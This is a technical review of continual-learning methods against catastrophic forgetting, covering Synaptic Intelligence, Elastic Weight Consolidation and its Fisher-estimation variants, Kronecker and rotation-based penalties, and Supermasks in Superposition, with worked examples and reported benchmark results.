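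In real training, ω overestimates the fall in loss because steps have finite size. On a quadratic, it is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), which is a third too much when ηh is 0.5. Gradient noise from small batches usually inflates ω further, and Zenke and colleagues compensate by setting c below 1.

Damping has the opposite effect. It multiplies the ideal score by d²/(d² + ξ), so with ξ = 0.1 a weight that moved by 0.05 gets only about 2 per cent of its ideal score. Benzing found that on permuted MNIST, where Zenke and colleagues used this value of ξ, the damping term made up almost the whole denominator, so the scores were close to ten times ω and dividing by distance had very little effect.

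When weights interact, Zenke and colleagues recover the curvature by averaging over random starting points. If the distances from the minimum along H's principal directions are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average of ω_i is ½σ²H_ii. Dividing by σ² gives half the diagonal of H. A network trains from only one starting point, though, so its ω_i may be far from the average. Even a perfect estimate of the diagonal would omit the off-diagonal entries, as the diagonal Fisher does.

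The other special case in "Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence" is a loss that curves in only one direction and is flat in all the rest. The paper describes this case as the interesting one for continual learning, because the flat directions leave room for later tasks, and concludes that the scores again match the diagonal of H. That conclusion doesn't hold for the method itself, which divides each ω_i by that weight's own squared movement. It would hold if the method divided every ω_i by the same number, the squared length of the whole move.

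Let u be the unit vector along the curved direction, h the curvature and d the distance travelled. Then ω_i = ½hd²u_i² and Δ_i² = d²u_i², so without damping Ω_i is h/2 for every weight that moves, and the penalty is uniform across those weights. With h = 10 and u = (0.96, 0.28), half the diagonal of H is 4.61 and 0.39, but the method gives both weights a score of 5.

Heavy damping corrects this fault. When ξ is much larger than every Δ_i², the scores are proportional to ω_i and therefore, in this case, to the diagonal of H. The large ξ used on permuted MNIST may have helped for this reason. If the weights do not interact, heavy damping does harm, because it makes the scores depend on how far each weight moved.

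### When the curvature changes along the path

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so information gathered far from the minimum applies equally well at the minimum. This is not true of other losses, such as L = ¼θ⁴. If a weight travels from 2 to 0 on this loss, its ω is 4 and its Ω is 1, although the curvature at 0 is zero. If the weight had started at 1, its Ω would have been 0.25, even though the loss function and the final weight are the same.

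The higher score can be useful. A penalty based on the curvature at 0 would not restrict this weight at all, yet moving it to 3 would raise the loss by about 20. The path-based penalty would add 9 for that move. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that Fisher scores at a single point understated the uncertainty about which weights were unimportant, and a score computed over a longer stretch of the loss can sometimes correct this error.

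Synaptic Intelligence can also underestimate a weight's importance. Suppose the loss is a narrow well in a plateau, L = 1 − exp(−θ²/2), and the weight moves from 3 to 0. The loss falls by 0.99 over a distance of 3, so Ω is 0.99/3² = 0.11, less than a quarter of the 0.5 that would match the curvature at the bottom. Moving the weight by 1 would then raise the loss by 0.39 but incur a penalty of only 0.11. In the extreme case, a weight that starts at exactly the right value and never moves gets a score of zero, however steeply the loss rises on either side.

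Zenke and colleagues accept that for general losses the score has no simple relation to the curvature at the end of training. They defend the score empirically, reporting that it correlates with the Fisher information in trained networks.

### The 2017 experiments

Zenke and colleagues tested the method on three image benchmarks. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. Adam adjusts each weight's step size according to that weight's recent gradients.

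| | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 pairs of digits | 10 shuffles | CIFAR-10, then 5 groups of 10 CIFAR-100 classes |
| Hidden layers | 2 of 256 units | 2 of 2,000 units | 4 convolutional, 1 dense of 512 units |
| Output layer | Separate for each task | Shared | Separate for each task |
| Passes over each task | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 | 256 |
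| Penalty strength c | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adam's running averages | Reset between tasks | Kept | Reset between tasks |

On split MNIST, accuracy on the first two digit pairs, averaged over ten runs, dropped only slightly with the penalty but fell to chance with plain training. The separate output layers made this easier, since each task's loss covered only its own two digits and the test was task-incremental. The penalty does far worse in the class-incremental setting.

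Permuted MNIST is a harder test in this respect because all ten tasks share one output layer. Zenke and colleagues used a network with about 5.6 million weights and chose c with a coarse search on held-out images. With the penalty, the network stayed highly accurate on the first task while learning nine more, and its final accuracy was only slightly below that of a network trained on all the tasks together. Plain training and training with dropout did far worse. Elastic Weight Consolidation had similar accuracy, but Zenke and colleagues copied its curve from Kirkpatrick and colleagues' published figure instead of running the method on their own network.

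Zenke and colleagues also compared the values of ω across tasks. In the first layer, these were uncorrelated with or without the penalty, as expected when each task shuffles the pixels differently. In the second layer, training without the penalty increasingly changed the same weights for different tasks, which they consider the likely cause of the forgetting. The penalty largely removed the correlation in this layer.

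This need not conflict with Kirkpatrick and colleagues' finding that tasks shared weights near the output, because the two measurements differ. Fisher scores reflect which weights a task relies on when training ends, while ω records which weights moved to learn it. A later task can rely on an old weight without moving it, in which case ω assigns that weight no importance for the later task.

The CIFAR experiment used a small convolutional network, the default example in the Keras software library, with about 1.25 million weights. After all six tasks, the penalised network had similar accuracy on each, whereas the unpenalised one was less accurate the older the task was. The penalised network did better on every task except the last, which neither network had had a chance to forget.

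Zenke and colleagues also compared the penalised network with networks trained from scratch on one task each. The single-task networks fitted their training images better, but the penalised network matched or beat them on new images. The exception was CIFAR-10, presumably because it has ten times as many examples per class, which makes overfitting less of a problem. They concluded that the penalty improves generalisation as well as memory. This comparison alone cannot establish that, because the penalised network had also learned from earlier tasks.

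In a smaller experiment, the same kind of network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with and without the penalty. Over ten runs, the penalised network was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on the second group, and the gain appeared for values of c from 0.1 to 10. Here both networks had the same earlier training, so the penalty itself seems to have helped. The last task of the longer sequence showed no such gain, which suggests that the benefit is not general.

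### Comparison with Elastic Weight Consolidation

Benzing ran both methods on the same networks and tuned the penalty strength of each. Average accuracy on permuted MNIST was 97.2 per cent for Synaptic Intelligence and 97.1 for Elastic Weight Consolidation, a difference well within the error. On the CIFAR sequence, the figures were 74.4 and 73.1 per cent. A uniform penalty reached only 88 per cent on permuted MNIST, so the importance scores helped in both methods. Benzing also changed the 2017 procedure in a way that affects the CIFAR figures, usually giving the network fresh random weights at the start of each task and letting the penalty pull them back toward the anchor. This worked slightly better and called for a c of 5 instead of 0.5.

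Ehret and colleagues compared Synaptic Intelligence with online Elastic Weight Consolidation in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. On five tasks that required memorising a short pattern and reproducing it in a new order, Synaptic Intelligence averaged 94.0 per cent at the end of training and online Elastic Weight Consolidation averaged 98.7. On ten sound-classification tasks, Synaptic Intelligence scored 66.9 per cent, online Elastic Weight Consolidation 65.6 and plain training 49.0. Neither method is reliably better, and the choice between them depends more on procedure.

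Elastic Weight Consolidation computes its scores in a separate phase after training on a task, so it still needs examples of that task. Synaptic Intelligence does not, so the learner can discard each example after its final use. But Synaptic Intelligence has to run from the start, because ω cannot be recovered if it was not recorded during training, whereas Fisher scores can still be computed from a trained network and some of its data.

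One of Zenke and colleagues' main arguments for Synaptic Intelligence was that it needs little computation. The exact Fisher diagonal requires a gradient for every possible answer to every example, so the computation grows with the number of outputs. A permuted-MNIST task with 60,000 images and ten possible answers needs 600,000 gradients, half as many as 20 passes of training. Benzing sampled only 1,000 images, which required 10,000 gradients, under 1 per cent of the number used in training, and still matched Synaptic Intelligence. Synaptic Intelligence therefore saves little computation on these benchmarks, though the saving could matter for a network with many thousands of outputs if the Fisher diagonal were computed without sampling.

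Synaptic Intelligence spreads its extra computation over training. Each step needs a multiplication and an addition per weight, which is little compared with the gradient calculation that training already requires. However, it uses more memory than Online Elastic Weight Consolidation, which stores two extra numbers per weight by Ehret and colleagues' count. Synaptic Intelligence stores four: the anchor, the accumulated score, the running sum and a temporary copy of the weight from before the current step.

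Synaptic Intelligence computes its scores continuously but still requires task boundaries, because it updates Ω and moves the anchor only when a task ends. Zenke and Laborieux regard this requirement as a critical drawback of both penalties. The 2017 method also lacks the decay factor that Schwarz and colleagues added to Elastic Weight Consolidation, so its accumulated scores never shrink.

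## How accurate the importance scores are

Both penalties estimate how much task A's loss will rise as training on B moves the weights, without using A's data again. The estimate is right only if A's loss is close to quadratic over the distance the weights move, the increase in loss from moving many weights together equals the sum of the increases from moving each one alone, and the program computes each score correctly.

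### The quadratic approximation

The Fisher information also measures how far a network's outputs drift when its weights change. If the weights move by δ, then ½δᵀFδ approximates the KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes that the approximation holds only when the distributions are close together. The theory gives no threshold for how close they must be, so it has to be found by experiment.

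Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) ran two relevant experiments in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. They used a single running penalty of the kind Huszár proposed and scaled it as Bayes' rule requires, so the right penalty strength, λ, would be 1 if the approximation were perfect. On 50 permuted-MNIST tasks, accuracy on the first task decayed with λ = 1, and λ = 3 worked best. The penalty therefore slightly understated the damage. A network that learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with ten shared outputs, needed a stronger penalty. The first stage of its training keeps lowering the outputs for the absent digits, so the network never reaches the kind of minimum that the derivation assumes.

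In their other test, Ritter and colleagues used the old data to recompute every earlier task's curvature at the newest weights. This made no significant difference to accuracy. If the curvature had changed much, the fresh estimates should have helped. But the test covers only short distances, because the penalty keeps the weights from moving far. In the noise test by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, supposedly harmless disturbances hurt Atari play, which suggests that larger moves can leave the region where the approximation holds.

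### Weights that act together

Suppose A's loss depends on n weights only through their sum, so that moving them by δ₁, …, δₙ raises the loss by (δ₁ + … + δₙ)². As a quadratic form this is δᵀMδ, where M is an n-by-n matrix of ones. Moving every weight by the same amount ε raises the loss by n²ε². The diagonal approximation keeps only the n ones on M's diagonal, so it predicts an increase of nε², which is too low by a factor of n. The approximation can also overestimate the increase. Moving half the weights up by ε and the other half down by ε leaves the sum and the loss unchanged, but the approximation still predicts an increase of nε².

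Raising λ cannot correct both errors. Let S be the change in the sum, and let B's loss be (S − 1)². Joint training would give S = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 on A. With 100 weights and the diagonal penalty at its nominal strength, training on B gives S = 0.99 and a loss of 0.98 on A. Making the penalty 100 times stronger brings S back to 0.5, but it also multiplies by 100 the penalty on changes that leave the sum unchanged and so do A no harm.

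Real networks contain many such groups of weights. A unit's input is a weighted sum of activities, and the gradient for each weight is the activity it multiplies times a shared error signal. If the activities are all positive or zero, as they are after the usual hidden-layer function, a single example pushes all the weights with nonzero inputs in the same direction. The diagonal underrates the importance of these coordinated changes.

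In *Rotate your Networks*, Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the Fisher matrix the diagonal misses in a tiny MNIST network with ten units in each hidden layer. In the second layer, which has 100 weights, the diagonal held 40.8 per cent of the matrix's energy (normally the sum of its squared entries). It would have held 100 per cent if the weights did not interact, and 1 per cent if they affected the output only through their sum.

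### Keeping the correlations

Ritter and colleagues kept the interactions within each layer by exploiting a regularity in the mathematics. If a layer computes h = Wa, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weights W_ij and W_kl is

a_j a_l × ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_k

One factor depends only on the layer's inputs and the other only on its outputs. For a single example, the layer's whole matrix of second derivatives is therefore the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. For a full dataset, Ritter and colleagues average each factor separately, which treats the two as independent. They also ignore interactions between layers. In the example of the sum, where every activity equals 1, the input factor is the matrix of ones, and the method gives the correct change in loss.

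A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights. Its full matrix would have 6.1 billion entries, compared with about 625,000 in the two Kronecker factors and 78,400 in the diagonal. The Kronecker penalty also adds two matrix multiplications per layer to each training step. The sum of two Kronecker products is not generally a Kronecker product, so a learner must either keep separate factors for every task or approximate again. Ritter and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for later tasks to stop training from diverging, particularly with the Kronecker version.

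On the 50 permutations, a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units averaged over 90 per cent accuracy with the Kronecker version, almost as good as joint training and well ahead of the diagonal methods. The team then trained a small convolutional network, with a separate output layer for each dataset, on five image datasets in turn: MNIST, letters in different typefaces, clothing, street-sign digits and CIFAR-10.

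| Accuracy (%) after all five datasets | MNIST | Street signs | CIFAR-10 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 87.3 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation, one penalty per task | 97.8 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.0 |
| Single penalty, diagonal | 96.5 | 81.8 | 53.8 | 82.7 |
| Single penalty, Kronecker | 97.2 | 85.6 | 59.1 | 85.4 |

Most of the gain from keeping correlations came on the later, harder datasets. The diagonal penalty protected the early tasks about as well but made the later ones harder to learn, as one would expect if it also resists changes that wouldn't harm the early tasks. The table is also relevant to the dispute over Huszár's correction, because it shows one penalty per task and a single penalty doing about equally well. On permuted MNIST, though, the single penalty was better, especially in its diagonal form.

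Liu and colleagues kept the diagonal and changed the coordinates instead. A penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix is the same in any coordinates, but a penalty that uses only the diagonal depends on which coordinates are chosen. In the example of the sum, suppose n new coordinates replace the n weights, and one of them is the sum divided by √n. Only that coordinate affects A's loss, so the matrix's single nonzero entry is on the diagonal, and the diagonal is exact.

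To find good coordinates for a real layer, the method computes the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs and in the gradients at its outputs. It inserts fixed rotations before and after the layer, and adjusts the weights between them so that the network's outputs stay the same. Training and the penalty then work on the rotated weights. In the tiny MNIST network, this raised the diagonal's share of the energy from 40.8 to 74.4 per cent. The method adds two fixed layers for every trained one, which increases memory use and computation, and it needs new rotations after each task.

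Liu and colleagues did not tell the network which task each test image came from. Rotation raised average accuracy from 89.3 to 93.1 per cent with the digits split into two groups of five, and from 37.5 to 42.5 per cent with CIFAR-100 split in half. After four tasks on photographs of human actions, ordinary Elastic Weight Consolidation averaged 23.0 per cent and had forgotten the first task completely. The rotated version averaged 37.2 per cent, but its accuracy on the first task fell from 81.5 to 12 per cent. But when only the convolutional layers of the digit network were rotated, it remembered the first task less well at four of the five penalty strengths tested.

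### A nearly rank-1 Fisher in diffusion models

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that the diagonal leaves out almost all of the Fisher matrix in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. When an input is nearly all noise, the correct output is close to a scaled copy of the input. If the network is roughly linear for such inputs, every example's gradient points along the same line and only its length varies. The Fisher matrix is then approximately cμμᵀ, where μ is the average gradient and c is a number. Like the matrix of ones in the earlier example, this matrix has rank 1, which means that the loss curves in only one direction.

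They checked this on an MNIST diffusion model small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in memory. At one high noise level, the second-largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the second most curved direction) was 2.2 per cent of the largest. At a low noise level it was just under 40 per cent, so the rank-1 approximation is much less accurate there. The diagonal approximation's relative error was close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as if the whole matrix were replaced with zeros.

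The resulting penalty, (λ/2)c(μᵀ(θ − θ*))², needs only one vector and one extra number per task, so it takes about the same storage as the diagonal. But it depends on training being incomplete, because at an exact minimum the average gradient is zero and gives no direction to protect.

Wang and colleagues tested the rank-1 penalty on image generation, usually together with replay, in which a frozen copy of the previous model generated images and the new model learned to remove noise from them as the copy did. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, and forgetting by how much a task's FID rose after the model had learned that task. On small versions of the ImageNet photographs, split into 20 tasks of 50 classes, replay alone gave forgetting of 46.2 and a final FID of 69.0. Adding a diagonal penalty reduced forgetting to 25.8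 but raised final FID to 73.8, so the images were slightly worse overall. Adding the rank-1 penalty instead reduced forgetting to 15.2 and final FID to 48.5.

Without replay, the better Fisher estimate gave no clear gain. On ImageNet, the rank-1 penalty had a lower final FID than the diagonal (74.3 against 86.1) but more forgetting (41.3 against 34.2). On CIFAR-10, both did slightly worse than no penalty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the solutions for different tasks lying in separate regions of weight space, with no solution that works for both. Estimating the loss precisely around task A's solution then helps little, because task B's solution is too far away.

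The comparison used three runs per method. Both penalties had the same strength, 15,000, so tuning might narrow the gap. The finding may also be specific to diffusion models. In a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, the leading direction accounted for about half the total curvature, compared with roughly 99 per cent in the diffusion model at high noise.

### Estimating the Fisher information

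Even the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix has to be computed correctly, and implementations differ in how they average over the network's possible outputs. Gido van de Ven compares the options in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*.

The exact Fisher takes a gradient for every possible answer to every image, squares it and weights the square by the probability the network gives that answer. The sampled Fisher draws one answer per image from the network's own probabilities, which is correct on average but noisy. The empirical Fisher uses only the true label. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, simplify further by combining the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. Van de Ven thinks this batched version is probably the most common in published work.

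The differences are large when a network is confident. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the probability of answer k, and y_k is 1 for the label and 0 otherwise. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is this slope times the weight's input. With an input of 1 and logits of 5, 0 and −5, the scores are as follows.

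| Answer | Logit | Probability | Exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 |
| Wrong | −5 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |

For the correct answer, the exact score is p(1 − p) and the empirical score is (1 − p)², almost 150 times smaller. The sampled Fisher usually draws the correct answer and gives the same value as the empirical score. About once in 150 draws, it picks another answer and gives a value near 1, which raises the average to the exact score.

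Van de Ven ran Elastic Weight Consolidation with each version, choosing the best λ for each and averaging over 30 runs. On task-incremental split MNIST, every version reached about 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent without a penalty, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. On CIFAR-10 split into five pairs of classes, the versions' results differed more.

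| | Accuracy (%) | Total training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, from 500 images | 84.6 | 668 |
| Sampled | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.3 | 817 |
| Batched | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

Van de Ven calls these differences significant and recommends the exact Fisher, computed on fewer images if time is short. The evidence that the exact Fisher gives higher accuracy is only suggestive, because it beats the empirical version by 1.6 points with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77, and chance could produce this gap if the runs were independent. The case for using 500 images is stronger, since that took no longer than the batched version and was at least as accurate. The MNIST result also shows that copying λ from another paper is unsafe unless both programs compute the scores the same way.

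Importance scores vary greatly between weights. In an image classifier described in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018), only a few weights had high Fisher scores, and the implementation capped every score at 0.001. A cap reduces the extra protection for the most important weights, but it helps keep training from diverging when λ is large.

### Confident predictions

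As a network grows more confident, the exact Fisher shrinks in proportion to 1 − p and the empirical Fisher in proportion to (1 − p)². The exact Fisher is correct to be tiny, because the loss is almost flat where the network is confident, but the loss becomes steep further away. Suppose a task has two answers and the logit in favour of the right one is 5, which gives a loss of 0.007. Lowering the logit to 0 leaves the network guessing and raises the loss by 0.69, but a quadratic with the correct curvature at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.08. Huszár's condition for replacing curvature with the Fisher information was near-perfect performance on task A, which is also when the scores nearly vanish.

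Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, consider vanishing scores the main reason for the method's poor results. To fix this, they multiply all the logits by −1, but only while computing the scores. The network then appears confidently wrong, so the slopes are large. In the three-answer example, the score for the correct answer's weight rises from 0.000045 to 0.9999.

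Liu and Chang argue that the wrong answers contribute almost nothing to the reversed scores. But the reversed probabilities add up to 1, so whatever probability the correct answer loses goes to the wrong ones. In the example, nearly all of it goes to the least likely answer, whose weight scores 0.99, although changing that weight a little would hardly affect the output. Liu and Chang criticise Memory Aware Synapses, a related penalty that scores weights by how strongly they affect the size of the output, for this kind of unnecessary protection. The problem is milder in their own measurements. For CIFAR-100 images of one class, the reversed scores added up to 41.4 for the correct class and at most 11.1 for the four others they list, compared with 25.5 and 18.1 for Memory Aware Synapses. The plain score for the correct class was 0.22.

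In class-incremental tests with a standard image network trained from scratch, the reversed scores did best in every setting. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, final accuracy was 29.4 per cent with reversed logits, 23.4 with Memory Aware Synapses, 9.9 with Synaptic Intelligence and 10.6 with plain Elastic Weight Consolidation, which is about what a network would get by remembering only the last task. The largest gain, from 5.8 to 58.9 per cent, was on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 in the first task and the rest split across ten small tasks. That arrangement favours stability, because a network that learned the first 50 classes well and nothing afterwards could still score 40 per cent or more.

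Liu and Chang also tested both versions of the penalty on a pretrained transformer that answers questions about images, training it on four tasks in turn. After the fourth task, the model trained with reversed logits scored 33.6 per cent on the first task and 66.5 per cent on the second, compared with 18.7 and 52.1 per cent under the plain penalty. Both versions reached about 59 per cent on the fourth task.

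These results show that the new scores work, but not how much of the gain comes from better scores and how much from a stronger penalty. Liu and Chang varied λ from 1,000 to 50,000 for their own method but report no such search for the plain one. Judging by the scores of 41.4 and 0.22, the plain penalty on those weights would be nearly 200 times weaker at the same λ. The image experiments also build on PyCIL, whose version of Elastic Weight Consolidation uses the batched Fisher. A larger λ could correct for scores that are all too small by the same factor, but not for errors in their relative sizes, which arise when the network is much more confident on some tasks or examples than on others.

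### What Synaptic Intelligence measures

Synaptic Intelligence records its scores during training, but Benzing showed that in practice they mostly measure something other than each weight's contribution to the fall in loss.

The weight's running sum is biased because the program uses the same small batch of examples to estimate the slope and to update the weight. Write the batch's gradient as g + σ, where g is the true slope and σ is noise that averages to zero. Plain gradient descent moves the weight by −η(g + σ), so the program adds η(g + σ)² to the running sum. On average this is ηg² plus η times the average of σ². Only ηg² is the weight's real contribution, but the noise term is always positive and builds up over training. In Benzing's experiments, this bias was five to six times larger than the rest of the sum.

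Benzing then tested the two parts separately. Using one batch for the update and an independent one for the slope removes the bias, and subtracting this unbiased estimate from the original leaves only the bias, which comes from noise. On permuted MNIST, the original scored 97.2 per cent, the bias alone 97.2 and the unbiased version 96.3. On the CIFAR sequence, they scored 74.4, 75.1 and 72.5 respectively. These results contradict the original reasoning behind Synaptic Intelligence, which implies that the unbiased version should do best and the bias alone should be useless. The unbiased version still did far better than a uniform penalty on permuted MNIST.

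Noise works as a measure of importance because its size is related to the Fisher information. The Adam optimiser divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of the weight's squared batch gradients. Each addition to Synaptic Intelligence's running sum is therefore roughly proportional to (g + σ)²/√v. Benzing argues that over a whole task these additions give a total proportional to v/√v, or √v. Since v is a rough estimate of the Fisher score, Synaptic Intelligence approximates the square root of the score that Elastic Weight Consolidation uses. The correlation between Synaptic Intelligence's scores and √v was almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task. It was lower on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also influenced the updates.

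Benzing found that Memory Aware Synapses also approximates the square root of the Fisher. Taking the root compresses the scores, so a weight with 100 times the Fisher score of another gets only 10 times the protection. This has no theoretical justification in continual learning, but it does not visibly hurt accuracy. Elastic Weight Consolidation scored 97.1 per cent on permuted MNIST with or without the root. On CIFAR, it scored 73.5 per cent with the root and 73.1 per cent without it.

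This account also led Benzing to predict that Synaptic Intelligence would perform worse with large batches, which contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy fell from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent on permuted MNIST and from 74.4 to 70.0 on CIFAR. A variant that estimates the square root of the Fisher directly stayed at 97.1 and 74.4. By the original reasoning, larger batches should have helped Synaptic Intelligence, because they make the estimate of each weight's contribution more accurate.

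## Supermasks in Superposition

Elastic Weight Consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence let every weight move and try to estimate the damage. Supermasks in Superposition needs no such estimate, because the network's weights start out random and never change. For each task the method learns a mask M, and the network's output on that task is

p = f(x, W ⊙ M)

Here W are the fixed weights, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask entry, which is 0 or 1. The method is useful only if a network of random weights contains subnetworks that perform well and the program applies the right mask at test time.

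### Two masks over the same weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and four random weights, each 1 or −1:

y₁ = x₁ − x₂

y₂ = x₁ + x₂

The layer gives answer 1 if y₁ is larger and answer 2 if y₂ is larger. Two masks that each keep two of the weights turn it into two different classifiers.

| | Weights kept | Outputs (y₁, y₂) | Gives answer 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | x₁ to y₁, x₂ to y₂ | (x₁, x₂) | x₁ > x₂ |
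| Mask B | x₂ to y₁, x₁ to y₂ | (−x₂, x₁) | x₁ + x₂ < 0 |

For the input (3, 1), the network outputs 1 with mask A and 2 with mask B. Four weights allow only 2⁴ = 16 masks, but a small MNIST network with 266,000 weights allows 2²⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰.

With so many masks to choose from, some should be good by chance. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) argue that if each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a well-trained network to match its accuracy, the probability that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. This approaches zero as the network gets wider and S grows rapidly. The formula is only a heuristic because it treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. Theorists have since proved that good masks exist in sufficiently large random networks, as Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues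 (2026) recount in *Double-Scoring*, but finding those masks is harder.

### Edge-popup

Zhou, Lan and colleagues coined the word "supermask" in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). They trained a network on MNIST, noted which weights ended up largest, and kept only those weights in the original, untrained network. The masked network classified nearly 40 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They then learned masks directly by giving each weight a trainable probability of being switched on. The best masks reached 98.0 per cent on MNIST and 76.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7 and 78.3 per cent for networks with trained weights. These masks were applied to networks with every weight set to plus or minus a constant, and the surviving weights were scaled up to make up for the missing ones.

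That method draws a fresh random subnetwork at every step, so it almost never sees the same one twice. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that this made training unstable and proposed edge-popup, which involves no sampling. It gives each weight w_uv, connecting unit u to unit v, a score s_uv. At each step the program switches on the top k per cent of weights in each layer by score and computes the loss. It then updates all the scores, including those of weights that are off:

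s_uv ← s_uv − η (∂L/∂I_v) w_uv Z_u

Z_u is the output of unit u, I_v is the total input to unit v, and η is the learning rate.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train the scores. A small change in a score usually does not change which weights are in the top k per cent, so the gradient is zero. When the selection does change, mask entries jump between 0 and 1. Edge-popup therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if each mask entry were equal to its score.

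For example, suppose a layer has a single unit with incoming weights of 1 and −1, both inputs are 1, and the mask can keep only one weight. The scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first weight is on and the unit's total input is 1. If the slope of the loss with respect to the total input is 0.2, a step with η = 1 changes the scores to 0.3 and 0.6. The second weight then replaces the first, which changes the total input to −1 and, to first order, lowers the loss by 0.4.

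Ramanujan and colleagues show that any such swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth and the unit's input changes little enough for second-order terms to be ignored. The guarantee is only approximate because a swap is a discrete change. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) argues that the straight-through estimator can bias and slow the search.

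Leaving the weights untrained lowers accuracy, especially on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, a standard 50-layer image network (ResNet-50) reached 76.1 per cent with trained weights. With random weights and a mask that kept 30 per cent of them, it reached 68.6 per cent if every weight was plus or minus a constant and 61.7 per cent if the weights came from a normal distribution. A wider network narrowed the gap, scoring 73.3 per cent with 20.6 million of its 69 million random weights switched on. A trained 34-layer network of 21.8 million weights got the same score.

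The user also has to choose k. On CIFAR-10, values between 30 and 70 per cent worked best, which Ramanujan and colleagues attribute to the number of possible masks being largest when half the weights are on. Christopherson and colleagues consider the choice of k the main bottleneck, because the best density may differ from layer to layer and no theory predicts it. They give each layer twice as many scores as weights and keep the top half of the scores. The extra scores belong to no weight, so the share of real weights that survives can vary between layers.

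They tested it on small pictures of clothing, using 5,000 of them to learn each mask. With 90 per cent of the weights switched off, edge-popup scored 77.7 per cent. The new method scored 82.7 per cent, but with only 81 per cent of the weights switched off, so its subnetwork was nearly twice as large. With 90 per cent switched off, it scored 78.0 per cent, about the same as edge-popup.

### One hundred ImageNet tasks

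Wortsman and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each and used edge-popup to learn a mask for each task over a single ResNet-50 with random weights. At test time they gave the network each image's task. They compared the masks with separate networks and with BatchEnsemble, which trains the weights on the first task and then learns a simple rescaling of those weights for each later task.

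| | Average accuracy (%) | Storage (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 92.55 | 10,223 |
| Supermasks, densest | 89.58 | 195 |
| Supermasks, medium | 88.68 | 101 |
| Supermasks, sparsest | 86.37 | 65.5 |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.50 | 125 |

The random weights take up almost no storage, because a program can regenerate them from the seed of its random number generator. The rest of the storage holds a list of the weights that each mask keeps. At two bytes per entry, the densest masks can have kept at most about 4 per cent of the network's weights. These accuracies are much higher than the 68.6 per cent above because the network had only ten classes to choose from, and the right one was known to be among them.

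When the task is known, the network forgets nothing, so backward transfer is exactly zero. This requires keeping a separate copy, for each task, of anything else that training changes. Batch normalisation's running averages are one example. They may have caused problems in the replication of Elastic Weight Consolidation, and Wortsman and colleagues stored a set of them for every task.

Separate networks for each task do not forget either, so masks have an advantage only if they take less storage or allow transfer between tasks. They did both on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes. Masks learned from scratch averaged 89.6 per cent accuracy, which rose to 91.7 per cent when each new task's scores started from the average of the earlier masks. Separate networks, each also trained on the preceding tasks, reached 91.6 per cent but needed 36 times the storage. Transfer between masks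 helps only later tasks, because a finished mask never changes.

### Inferring the task

If nobody supplies the task identity, the program has to work out which mask to use. Wortsman and colleagues assume that the right mask will give a confident answer and the wrong ones will not. They measure confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the probability of answer v. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely.

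Running the network once with each of k masks and picking the lowest entropy would take k passes. The method instead mixes all the masks, which is the "superposition" in its name:

p(α) = f(x, W ⊙ Σ_i α_i M_i)

Each coefficient α_i starts at 1/k, so a weight that half the masks keep is half on. The program computes the entropy of this blended network's output and its slope with respect to each coefficient. The one-step procedure picks the mask whose coefficient would lower the entropy fastest:

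chosen task = the i with the largest −∂H/∂α_i

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The program must still compare the result with every stored mask, so part of the work grows with the number of tasks.

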